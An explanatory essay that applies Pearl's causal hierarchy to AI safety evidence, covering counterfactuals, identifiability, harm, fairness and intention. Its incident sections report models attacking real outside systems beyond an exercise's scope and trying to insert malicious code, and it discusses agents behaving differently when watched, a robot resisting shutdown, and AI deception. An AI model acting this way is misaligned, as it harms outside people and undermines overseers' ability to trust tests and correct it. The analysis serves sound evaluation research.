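# What observation and experiment can and cannot show about what an AI system would have done

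## What does it mean to say what an AI would have done?

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "the patient would have lived without the drug" or "the agent would have stopped if someone had been watching". Philosophers have discussed such claims since David Hume, and in the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave them a mathematical form. Pearl writes causes as equations and sorts questions about them into three layers. The observational layer covers questions about what one sees, the interventional layer covers questions about what follows if somebody sets a variable, and the counterfactual layer covers questions about what would have happened in the same case. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches these layers to seeing, doing and imagining.

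People who build and test AI systems often make counterfactual claims, usually without identifying them as such. After an accident, an engineer says that a filter would have prevented it. An evaluator sees a model behave well and wonders whether it would have done so unobserved. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, faced this second question in April 2026. Its testers had checked whether two of Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research and saw no spontaneous attempts, but said they could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised a test.

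### The watched agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own with software tools. Suppose an agent's operators send it an instruction to stop partway through a task. On some runs the agent's prompt contains a notice that a person is watching, and on others it does not. Let X = 1 when the notice is present and X = 0 when it is absent. Let Y = 1 when the agent obeys the instruction and Y = 0 when it carries on.

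Old logs can show how often the watched agents obeyed. This is P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the probability of obeying among runs where the notice happened to be present, or P(y | x) in general. New runs can show how often agents would obey if the notice went into every prompt. Pearl writes this as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), or P(y | do(x)) in general, where "do" marks that a person set the variable. We can also ask, about one particular run in which a watched agent stopped, whether that agent would have stopped without the notice. The general form of this question is P(Y_x' = y' | X = x, Y = y), the probability that Y would have been y' had X been x', given that X was x and Y was y.

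In conversation these pass for the same question. They can have quite different answers, and a small model shows how.

### A causal model of the agent

A structural causal model is a set of functions, one per variable, that determine each variable from its causes and from unobserved noise. The noise, which Pearl also calls "exogenous variables", is everything that affects the outcome but that the model doesn't explain. For a language model, it includes the random draws that pick each next word. A complete causal model also assigns a probability to each value of the noise. Once the noise is fixed, the functions determine every other variable. A unit is a single case with its noise fixed, which in medicine is usually a patient and here is one run of the agent.

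Suppose, with invented numbers, that three equations govern the watched agent:

- D = U_D. The task is long (D = 1) or short (D = 0), each in half of all runs.
- X = D if U_X = 1, and X = 1 − D otherwise. U_X equals 1 in 80% of runs, so the operators mostly put the notice on long tasks.
- Y = 1 if U_Y ≤ t(X, D), and Y = 0 otherwise. U_Y is a number between 0 and 1, every value equally likely, and it measures how reluctant the agent is to stop in that run.

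The threshold t is also the share of runs in which the agent obeys:

| | Short task (D = 0) | Long task (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice present (X = 1) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Notice missing (X = 0) | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The notice makes agents more obedient on both kinds of task, but it appears to make them slightly less obedient when the logs for both are combined. Watched agents obeyed in 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 66% of cases, while unwatched agents obeyed in 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 70%. The combined rates are misleading because four fifths of the watched runs are long tasks, where agents are worse at stopping, compared with one fifth of the unwatched runs.

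An intervention replaces the equation for X with a constant and leaves the other equations alone, so the notice no longer depends on task length. With the notice in every prompt, agents obey in 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 75% of runs. With it in none, they obey in 55%, so the notice adds 20 percentage points. A randomised experiment carries out this replacement physically, because a coin flip decides which runs get the notice. Drug trials and internet companies' A/B tests rely on the same operation, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out.

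These averages summarize individual runs. The potential outcome Y_x(u) is the value Y would take in run u if somebody set X to x, so every run has two potential outcomes, Y_1(u) with the notice and Y_0(u) without it. If the notice was present, what the agent did is Y_1(u), and nobody observes Y_0(u). *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) follows the statistician Paul Holland in calling this the fundamental problem of causal inference. An experiment gets around the problem by averaging. The 20 points are the mean of Y_1 − Y_0 over all runs, and the difference in an individual run may be larger or smaller than this mean.

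Wang and colleagues also stress that a potential outcome needs a well-defined treatment, which is easy to forget with prompts. "Unwatched" could mean a prompt with no notice, or a prompt with a notice that nobody is watching, and an agent may respond differently to these two interventions. Here, "unwatched" means a prompt with no notice.

### Computing what one run would have done

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a three-step procedure, whose steps he calls abduction, action and prediction. We can apply it to a run in which the task was long, the notice was present and the agent stopped.

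Abduction means using what happened to work out what the noise could have been. The threshold was 0.60 for a long task with the notice present. The agent stopped, so U_Y was between 0 and 0.60, and every value in that range remains equally likely.

Action means changing the cause by replacing the equation for X with X = 0. The task stays long, and the agent keeps whatever reluctance it had.

For the prediction step, we run the equations again without the notice. The threshold is then 0.30, so the agent stops only if U_Y is at most 0.30, which is half of the range from 0 to 0.60. The probability that this agent would have obeyed unwatched is therefore 50%, although only 30% of all agents on long tasks obey when an experimenter removes the notice. This agent's probability is higher because we know from abduction that it is not among the most reluctant. An investigator who did not know the length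 of the task would average over long and short tasks and get (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.80) / 0.66, or about 61%.

Pearl's rule for the action step is to change the mechanism only as much as needed to make the supposition true, even if the resulting world looks odd. We therefore remove the notice and keep the task long, even though operators in this story rarely leave the notice off a long task and a short task might be the most natural explanation for its absence. Pearl's example is the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started", which counts as true even though a world in which someone had disconnected the switch would look much more like ours.

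Counterfactuals also differ from ordinary conditionals about the past, a difference Pearl illustrates with the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly right, because Kennedy was killed. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much bolder claim. An investigator can confuse the two kinds of conditional when studying an agent. Suppose the investigator knows that the agent stopped but doubts whether the notice ever appeared. Then "if it was unwatched, it stopped unwatched" is certain, but it doesn't show whether a watched agent would have stopped without the notice.

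A choice that has no effect on average can have a large effect once the noise is held fixed. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. On average, guessing heads does as well as guessing tails, so the interventional effect of the guess is zero. But if we hold fixed that this coin landed tails, guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

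In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, also with invented numbers, all three layers disagree. Patients who took a drug survived in 74% of cases and patients who did not in 32%, which makes the drug look effective. Yet giving the drug to everyone would bring survival to 25%, against 40% if nobody took it. At the counterfactual layer, the drug would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died and killed about nine in ten of the untreated patients who survived. Treated patients did better because the doctors had been giving a dangerous drug to the people it helped, and the average effect alone could not have revealed that.

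### When the data fix the answer

All these results came from equations written down in advance. An investigator has only data, and other equations may fit the data equally well.

Suppose we change the model of the agent only so that, on long tasks without the notice, the agent stops if U_Y is above 0.70. On long tasks with the notice, it still stops if U_Y is at most 0.60. Agents on long tasks still obey 60% of the time when watched and 30% when unwatched, so the logs and the results of every experiment on the notice look the same. But the run that stopped while watched had a U_Y of at most 0.60, and under the new equation such a run never stops unwatched. The probability that this agent would have obeyed without the notice therefore drops from 50% to zero.

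A quantity is identifiable if any two causal models that satisfy the stated assumptions and agree on everything the data could reveal also agree on that quantity (*Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models*, 2024). The counterfactual about the watched agent is not identifiable, because two models agree on all the logs and experiments but one gives 50% and the other zero. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, in almost every causal model, observations do not determine all the effects of interventions, and observations and experiments together do not determine all the counterfactuals.

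Whether a quantity is identifiable depends on the data and the assumptions. If the logs record the length of each task, and if nothing else influences both the notice and the stopping, then the effect of setting the notice is identifiable from logs alone. The rate of obeying for each kind of task, weighted by how common that kind is, gives the 75% and 55%. In Pearl's notation, with s for the recorded background facts, P(Y_x = y) = Σ_s P(y | x, s) P(s). If the logs omit task length, this method does not work, however many logs there are.

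That last point separates identifiability from the problem of small samples. Ten million more runs would give the 60% and the 30% to several decimal places, but they would not favour either equation for Y, because both predict exactly those rates. *Computational Identifiability* (2026) notes that the usual definition of identifiability generally assumes infinite data or some similar idealisation, so sample size plays no part in it.

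Conversely, a quantity can be identifiable but very hard to estimate in practice. *What can be estimated?* (2019) observes that much of the literature on causal inference treats "identifiable" as another word for "estimable from data". *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of methods for analysing the choices of language models, reports that doubling the number of choices made under uncertainty cut the estimation error for one identifiable parameter by 27%. Error that shrinks with more data of the same kind is typical of a shortage of data.

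A more radical doubt is whether the missing answer exists at all. Pearl's framework assumes that each run has a definite noise value, and hence a definite Y_0, even if no one can find it out. The statistician Philip Dawid has questioned whether the counterfactual layer is meaningful. His approach, as Wang and colleagues describe it, treats causation in terms of decisions and their observable consequences, without counterfactuals. On Dawid's view, the choice between 50% and zero need not have a right answer, while on Pearl's it has one that cannot be found from these data.

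### Logs, tests and incident reports

Evidence about AI systems falls into the same layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate them with a model's refusal of harmful requests. Finding that some pattern in the model's internal activity accompanies refusals is an observation. Overwriting that activity and measuring how the refusal rate changes is an intervention. Asking what change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt, when it in fact complied, is a counterfactual. They complain that researchers often collect evidence of one kind and report it in terms that belong to a higher layer.

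Transcripts of past runs are observational evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none as severe, but this result describes only the runs it searched. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also by Anthropic, likewise describes past runs. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's scope and affected real people or organisations. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for that exercise, so the count alone provides no comparison with runs that lacked it.

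A test is interventional when researchers choose the prompt or the conditions, and randomising that choice keeps other causes from biasing the result. For its September assessment, Anthropic cut the transcript of one incident at chosen points, edited what came before and let Mythos 5 continue. When a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing in the context, the model stopped at once in 90% of continuations. When three of the model's own turns came after the reminder, it stopped in 40%. In another experiment, which resembles the case of the watched agent, the researchers asked the model whether its actions might do real harm, and sometimes described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Admissions rose from 13% to 27% when they did so. Anthropic says the effect is not large, and because it is a difference between averages, it does not show whether any given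 continuation without an admission would have contained one in private.

Explanations of a single incident are counterfactual. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, compares them to the "but for" test in civil courts, which treats a defendant as the cause of an injury if it would probably not have happened but for the defendant's act. Anthropic's statement that its incidents would not have occurred in properly isolated environments has this form. It is easy to accept because without a connection there is no route to an outside system, whatever the noise was in those runs.

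The motives behind an attack are much harder to establish. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examines why Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The evidence comes from experiments in simulated copies of the exercise, which *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports in full. In those copies, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It is therefore doubtful that a clearer warning about real people would have stopped the original run. But this is a pattern across new runs, and the original run was subject to its own random variation.

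In another of Anthropic's cases, an internal research model broke off its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. When the researchers resampled the run from earlier points, the model went on attacking in most of the continuations. Anthropic concluded that the stand-down, which had looked like a working safeguard, "may have been a lucky outcome".

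## Why do observation and experiment leave counterfactual claims open?

An experiment on the watched agent shows how often runs obey with the notice and how often without it, but not whether a given run would have had the same outcome either way. Very different agents can therefore produce identical test results.

### Two agents that no test can tell apart

Suppose one fair coin decides whether the notice appears (X), and a second fair coin (U) is the only noise that affects the agent. Here are two models of how the agent might respond:

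- In the no-effect model, Y = U. The agent obeys when U = 1, whether or not the notice is there.
- In the reversal model, Y = U with the notice and Y = 1 − U without it. Every run does one thing when watched and the opposite when unwatched.

The two coins can land in four equally likely ways. As before, Y_1 is what the agent would do with the notice and Y_0 what it would do without it.

| X | U | No-effect model: Y (Y_0, Y_1) | Reversal model: Y (Y_0, Y_1) |
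|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (0, 0) | 1 (1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (1, 1) | 0 (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 (0, 0) | 0 (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (1, 1) | 1 (0, 1) |

Bareinboim and colleagues adapted the pair from one of Pearl's constructions and illustrated it with a patient who took a treatment and died.

The logs look the same under both models, because each combination of X and Y turns up in a quarter of runs. Experiments also give the same results under both, with the agent obeying in half of the runs whether the operators put the notice in every prompt or take it out of every prompt. In a watched run where the agent carried on, U must be 0. If that run had been unwatched, the agent would still have carried on under the no-effect model, so the probability that it would have obeyed is 0 under that model, but 1 under the reversal model.

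Every answer between 0% and 100% fits the test results equally well. If a random 30% of runs follow the reversal equation and the rest follow the no-effect equation, tests still come out half and half, and the answer is 30%.

Logs and experiments together narrow the question. Without the notice, half of all runs would obey. Runs that were unwatched anyway account for half of that total, so the other half must come from the watched runs. Half of the watched runs would therefore have obeyed unwatched. The logs show that half of the watched runs did obey. The data fit both the no-effect model, in which these are the same runs, and the reversal model, in which the runs that would have obeyed unwatched are exactly the ones that disobeyed when watched.

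Experiments can reveal differences that don't show up in logs. Bareinboim and colleagues describe another model whose logs match those of these two exactly, although putting the notice in every prompt would raise obedience from a half to three quarters. In this model, the notice appears only when two coins match, and the agent normally obeys if coin one shows 1. It also obeys if the notice is present while coin one shows 0 and coin two shows 1. The logs never include that case because the notice doesn't appear on its own when the coins differ. A single experiment that forces the notice into those runs would reveal the extra rule, but no experiment on the notice can distinguish the no-effect model from the reversal model.

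### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that cases like the coin models are the rule. It formalizes an idea from *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008), which described each layer of the hierarchy as requiring more detailed information than the one below.

They first define what it would mean for a layer to add nothing. Let M* be the true model. The counterfactual layer "collapses" to the interventional layer, relative to M*, if every model that agrees with M* on all observations and experiments also agrees with it on all counterfactuals. An investigator could then compute the correct counterfactuals from any model that fits all the observations and experiments, even if its equations differed from those of M*.

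Informally, the theorem is that the layers almost never collapse. Formally, the models in which any collapse occurs have Lebesgue measure zero under a suitable encoding. Lebesgue measure is ordinary volume, extended to any number of dimensions. The encoding groups models that imply the same answer to every counterfactual question, and represents each group as a point whose coordinates are probabilities. A set of measure zero has no volume, like a line drawn inside a cube. A point drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of representing a model with a collapse.

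In the watched-agent example, a coin flip decides whether the notice appears, and each run belongs to one of four types: the agent obeys either way, carries on either way, obeys only when watched, or obeys only when unwatched. The four shares add up to 1, so each model corresponds to a point in a tetrahedron with one type at each corner. Experiments fix the obedience rates with and without the notice, and the models that match both rates form a line segment through the tetrahedron. The no-effect model and the reversal model are at opposite ends of one such segment.

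A collapse requires the segment to shrink to a single point, which happens only if one of the two rates is exactly 0% or 100%. The models with such rates lie along four of the tetrahedron's six edges, which have no volume.

### The swap

The proof has to show that models with many variables have the same freedom. For every model, without exception, there is another that matches all its observations but differs on some experiment. For example, if the variables are correlated, a single hidden cause might be setting all of them, in which case intervening on one would not change the others.

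Swapping outcomes between noise values can change the answer to a counterfactual question without changing any experimental result. In the no-effect model, half of the runs obey whether or not they are watched, and the other half carry on either way. We can take runs amounting to 5% of the total from each half and exchange their unwatched outcomes. The runs from the obedient half now obey only when watched, and those from the disobedient half obey only when unwatched. Every experiment gives the same result as before, because the obedient half loses as many unwatched runs that obey as the disobedient half gains. But of the 50% of runs that carry on when watched, a tenth would now obey if unwatched, so the probability that our run would have obeyed unwatched rises from 0 to 10%.

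Bareinboim and colleagues do the same with their example of the dangerous drug, which has three variables: high blood pressure, the drug and survival. They move a probability of 0.005 from each of two noise values to two new ones. This changes nothing that anyone could observe or test, but it raises by 0.005 the probability that a patient would survive both if high blood pressure were induced and if it were prevented. The method works on typical models because it needs little more than some probabilistic relationship between the variables.

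### When tests do settle a counterfactual

Suppose instead that the agent obeys exactly when the notice is present, so that Y = X. Any model that matches the experiments must then make every run obey with the notice and no run obey without it, because a noise value with positive probability that made the agent do otherwise would move one of the rates away from 100% or 0%. The experiments therefore show that an agent that obeyed with the notice would certainly not have obeyed without it. More generally, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) points out that the counterfactual layer collapses in any fully deterministic model, because each experiment has only one possible result and the results can be combined in only one way.

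This exception matters because a lot of software is deterministic. For example, if a permission check is certain to block every outgoing message without an approval token, it would have blocked the one in last week's incident, whatever else was happening in that run. Only the blocking rate has to be certain, so the conclusion holds whatever the probability that the agent sends a message when a token is present.

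Many AI agents combine a language model, which generates text by random sampling, with fixed code that checks the model's outputs and carries them out. Tests can settle what the fixed code would have done and still leave open what the model would have generated. Anthropic's claim that its incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments is about the fixed code.

### Can testing show that a system is an exception?

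A check that has blocked a million messages out of a million might still fail once in a billion. Testing alone cannot establish the exact 100% that a collapse requires. Ibeling and Icard, two of the original theorem's four authors, generalized this point in a second version of the theorem.

For their second version, Ibeling and Icard use topology, which describes only how close models are to one another. One reason is that "measure zero" depends on a choice of measure, which critics of such results have found arbitrary. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis about experimental results verifiable if some series of statistical tests, run on more and more data, accepts it with a probability approaching 1 when it is true, and never has more than a fixed risk of accepting it when it is false. They let the tester sample from every conceivable experiment at every step to make verification as easy as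 possible.

The verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets, in which every point's close neighbors also belong to the set. We can verify that the rate is above 99% but not that it is exactly 100%, because a rate slightly below 100% could produce the same data over any finite number of trials.

Ibeling and Icard then prove that the experimental results with a collapse form a "meager" set, topology's counterpart to a set of measure zero. A meager set has no open part, so no amount of experimental data can verify that a system is an exception. Experiments therefore also cannot verify any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the notice never makes a run less obedient.

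The topological version also covers models with infinitely many variables, and it holds even if the tester knows the order in which the variables take their values. Several quantities that people want to know can be left undetermined, including the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. The question about the watched agent that carried on has this form.

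### How much information is missing

Neither version of the theorem measures the size of the gap. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures it in bits using Kolmogorov complexity, which here is the length of the shortest computer program that prints all the counterfactual answers when given all the experimental results.

One of Emadi's constructions repeats the coin pair m times. Each copy follows either the no-effect equation or the reversal equation, so there are 2^m possible systems. All of them give identical results in every observation and every experiment that sets variables to fixed values, including those that set many at once. With 20 copies, there are about a million possible systems, and these observations and experiments provide none of the 20 bits needed to identify the real one.

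The gap can grow much faster than the system. Another construction has m inputs and m outputs, and each output has a hidden set of inputs. The output depends on whether an odd or even number of inputs in its set are on, and the result is then kept or flipped according to a fair coin toss. Each input may or may not belong to each output's set, so there are m² unknown links. With 20 inputs and 20 outputs, answering the counterfactual questions takes about 400 extra bits.

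The gap between what logs show and what experiments show can be equally large, but running the experiments closes it. Emadi describes a system with two layers of m switches, all of which are always on together or off together in the logs, so the logs can't show which switches in one layer control which in the other. Forcing a switch off reveals the ones that always go off with it, so 20 experiments recover all 400 links between two layers of 20. In the system of hidden sets, every experiment has the same result whichever links exist, so running more experiments doesn't help.

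Emadi built these systems to have large gaps, so the figures are not estimates for any real AI agent. The number of bits is also a poor guide to how much the gap matters in practice, since a single missing bit was enough to change the answer about the watched run from 0 to 1. The experiments only set the observed variables and exclude interventions on the noise.

Even an investigator with unlimited computing power would have no reason to prefer one coin model to the other. The difficulty of computing with counterfactuals is a separate matter, and it depends on the kind of statement involved. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) examines how hard it is to decide whether any causal model satisfies a given list of statements. If the statements can add probabilities and abbreviate long sums, the problem gets harder with each layer, under standard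 assumptions in complexity theory. If they can also multiply probabilities, the problem is equally hard at all three layers.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Bareinboim and colleagues assume finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no cycles, meaning that no variable helps to cause itself. These restrictions are mild for AI agents. A transcript is a finite string from a finite vocabulary. When an agent changes its surroundings and then reacts to them, a causal model can give each step its own variables.

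More importantly, the theorem sets no minimum size for the disagreement. The shift of 0.005 in the drug example prevents a collapse just as the jump from 0 to 1 does. If 99% of runs obey when unwatched and 50% obey when watched, then a watched run that disobeyed would have obeyed unwatched with at least 98% probability, which is precise enough for most purposes.

Without a collapse, the theorem guarantees only that at least one counterfactual is undetermined, and it may not be the one an investigator cares about. In another invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients choose between a human doctor and an AI system. Three quarters choose the AI system, and 90% of them survive. The rest choose the human, and 80% of them survive. Sending everyone to the AI system would bring survival to 88.75%, while sending everyone to the human would bring it to about 94%.

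Logs and an experiment together can answer the counterfactual question of how each group of patients would have done with the option it turned down. The patients who chose the AI system contribute 0.75 × 90 = 67.5 percentage points to its 88.75% survival rate in the experiment. The other quarter of patients, who chose the human, must contribute the remaining 21.25 points, so 85% of them would have survived with the AI system. The same method shows that about 98% of the patients who chose the AI system would have survived with the human. Both groups would have done better with the option they turned down, but whether a particular patient who died would have lived is still open.

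The theorem that Bareinboim and colleagues proved rules out using data from a lower layer to answer questions at a higher one without any assumptions. Researchers know this idea by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". Bareinboim and colleagues reject reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. They note that some of the best-known work in the field identifies modest assumptions under which lower-layer data do answer higher-layer questions.

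In *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, Chen and Du (2025) look for assumptions strong enough that all the remaining models agree on every causal question. One class they study is bijective models, in which different noise values always lead to different outcomes once the causes are fixed. This property alone can't be enough, because both coin models have it.

### Are engineered systems typical?

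Engineers write rules that contain exact zeros and ones rather than drawing their systems at random from a smooth distribution, and a set of measure zero can still contain everything that anyone builds. The rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, yet every ordinary number that a computer stores is rational. The same objection applies if smallness is defined topologically, since the rational numbers are also a meager set.

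The objection is correct for permission checks and similar code. It is much weaker for language models, because testers do not have to rely on what is true of "almost all" models. They can check the system in front of them. Ibeling and Icard give a condition under which experiments leave the counterfactual open. For the watched run that carried on, it is:

0 < P(X = 1, Y = 0) < P(X = 1) and 0 < P(Y_0 = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 0) < P(X = 1)

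The inequalities mean that some watched runs obeyed and others did not, and that some watched runs would have obeyed without the notice and others would not. Every term in them comes from the logs or from an experiment. Because the inequalities are strict, data can confirm them and so show that a system is not an exception. Testing cannot show that a system is an exception, because data can never confirm an exact 0% or 100%.

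Language models often pass this check easily. In Anthropic's edited transcripts, for example, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time with the reminder in one place and 40% of the time with it in the other. Both rates are well away from 0% and 100%, so without further assumptions they don't show whether a given continuation that went ahead with one placement would have stopped with the other.

The theorem applies to an investigator who has only data on how a system behaves. But Bareinboim and colleagues note that someone who knows the mechanisms themselves can compute any causal answer by simulating them. Similarly, a programmer learns that the permission check never fails by reading the code rather than by counting a million blocked messages.

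## Which safety claims about an AI are counterfactual, and which concern untested situations?

Those limits apply only to claims about what would have happened in the same run. More testing can answer many other questions about what an AI system would do.

Some safety claims concern unmet situations, in which nobody has observed or tested the AI system. Suppose nobody has ever sent the agent its stop instruction in Welsh. The developers may have no idea whether it would obey, but they can find out by sending the instruction in Welsh. They would be measuring the interventional probability P(Y = 1 | do(L = Welsh)), where L is the language of the instruction. Nobody has measured it yet, and old data may put little or no constraint on it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) treats an unfamiliar environment as a change to the mechanisms of a familiar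 one. In one example, a medical AI moves to patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Its record is compatible with its choosing either treatment for them, but anyone can find out which it chooses by presenting it with such patients.

A test may also stand in for a situation that it only resembles. Testers put the agent in a simulated office and measure P(Y = 1 | do(E = test)), where E is the environment, but they want to know P(Y = 1 | do(E = real)). The two can differ because the model picks up signs that it is in a test and behaves differently, which is called evaluation awareness, or because real offices are messier. One example is UK AISI's doubt in April 2026 about whether Anthropic's models would have behaved as well unobserved. This question is mostly about how the models behave in general, despite its past-tense wording, and better disguised tests would provide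 direct evidence on it. The obstacles to testing are practical but can be severe, since nobody will give an agent a real power station to see whether it sabotages it.

In Pearl's strict sense, a question is counterfactual only if it is about how a run that has already happened would have turned out under different conditions. If that run included the notice, we did not observe its outcome without the notice, and a new run would have different noise.

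### Counting the conditions

Bareinboim and colleagues define the layers by what can appear inside a single probability, which gives a practical way to sort claims. An interventional term such as P(Y_x = y) refers to one set of conditions. A counterfactual term such as P(Y_x = y, Z_w = z) joins outcomes under different conditions in the same unit. With S = 1 if the operators send the stop instruction, some common claims about the agent come out as follows:

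- "Watched agents have usually obeyed" is observational: P(Y = 1 | X = 1).
- "It will obey if told to stop" is interventional: P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)).
- "It will obey if told to stop while running a power station" is also interventional: P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1, E = power station)).
- "Watching makes it more obedient on average" is interventional: P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1) > 0.
- "It obeyed only because it was watched" is counterfactual: P(Y_0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).
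- "Watching never changes what it does" is counterfactual: P(Y_1 = Y_0) = 1.

The claim about the average effect has a separate term for each condition, so testers can estimate each term from its own batch of runs. The "only because" claim puts both conditions into one term, since the same run must have obeyed with the notice and be one that would have carried on without it. For the watched agent on a long task, this probability was 50% under one set of equations and 100% under another that fitted the same data.

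Claims about corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, can be interventional or counterfactual. "It stops when we tell it to" is interventional. "It stopped because we told it to" is counterfactual, because it rules out that the agent would have stopped anyway, perhaps because it had finished. If Y = 1 now means that the agent stops, the probability of this claim is P(Y_{S=0} = 0 | S = 1, Y = 1). "Yesterday's run would have stopped if we had told it to" is also counterfactual. A developer writing a requirement can usually choose the interventional wording, but an investigator explaining an incident often needs a counterfactual claim.

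### Harm

Some safety concepts are counterfactual by definition. On the most widely accepted philosophical account of harm, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. Suppose an agent takes action a in context x, and the outcome is y. Let ā be a default action, such as giving no treatment, and let U measure how well off the person is. The harm is

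h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | A = a, X = x, Y = y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The probability in this sum combines the incompatible conditions, because the person received action a and had outcome y, while Y_ā is the outcome the same person would have had under the default. The "max" drops cases where the default would have been worse, so a gain to one patient cannot cancel a loss to another.

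Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give 80% recovery, so a trial that counts recoveries cannot distinguish them. But the first treatment harms nobody, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

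The same paper proves that the difference in average utility between an action and the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. This is 0.3 − 0 for the first treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second. Trials measure this difference, which is 0.3 for both.

The 10% figure depends on the causal model. It follows if the second treatment is equally likely to kill patients who would have lived and patients who would have died. If it killed only patients who would have died anyway, the trial would give the same results, but the harm would be zero. A trial can therefore put bounds on the harm but cannot generally determine its exact value.

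*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition, which adds a default level of utility to the causal model. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an action is harmful if the person ends up below that level and would have done better under the alternatives. They argue that this definition counts some harmless actions as harmful. Under either definition, judging whether an action was harmful requires knowing how the same case would have gone under another action.

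### Fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction about a person fair if it would have had the same distribution had the person belonged to another group. Here A is the protected attribute, such as race, X is everything else on the person's record, and Ŷ is the prediction:

P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a' = y | X = x, A = a)

On the right-hand side, the person's record came about with A = a, but the prediction is the one the same person would have received with A = a'. Changing A can also change the record, but the person's noise stays the same.

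In one of their examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. An insurer that ignores race and prices by car colour alone therefore unfairly overcharges them. If the insurer uses both colour and race, and the relationships are linear, it can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race and recover aggressiveness. The price then depends only on aggressiveness and would have been the same had the driver been of another race.

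Comparing different people here would make the fair insurer look unfair. Among drivers with the same car colour, aggressiveness tends to differ by race, so the fair insurer charges drivers of different races different prices. Kusner and colleagues stress that this comparison is across individuals, whereas their definition concerns changes within one individual.

They also consider a stricter version that requires the prediction itself to stay the same: P(Ŷ_a = Ŷ_a' | X = x, A = a) = 1. This can fail even when the distributions match, for example if the predictor adds fresh random noise under each condition. They prefer the weaker version, partly because it is unclear whether such noise would be unfair to anyone.

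### Intention and deception

Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, which is parked nearby. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes intended results from merely foreseen ones by whether the agent would still want to act if the result were guaranteed. Bob would no longer want to light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he still would if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

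Let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative it could have followed. The central condition for intending an outcome Y, slightly simplified, is

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π}]

The left side is the agent's expected utility from what it does. The right side is its expected utility from the alternative, with Y held at the value it would have had under π. If the alternative is then at least as good, securing Y was the reason for choosing π over π̂. The term U_{Y_π} combines the incompatible conditions, since the agent follows π̂ while Y takes the value it would have had under π with the same noise. The full definition can fix several outcomes at once, each only under certain values of the noise, and it requires the sets of outcomes and noise values to be as small as possible to exclude side effects.

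Intermediate steps also count as intended. In another of their examples, a robot resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. If something else guaranteed that it would stay on, it would not need to resist, so it intends to stay on. A claim that an agent resists shutdown *in order to* finish its task is therefore counterfactual, while a claim about how often it resists is interventional. The definition uses the agent's own utilities and the causal relationships as the agent understands them, so applying it requires knowing the agent's beliefs as well as the facts.

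*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of deception from earlier work by Ward and others. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. On this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as if it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed it to be false. The false belief therefore adds a second counterfactual comparison, between what the other agent did and what it would have done with different information.

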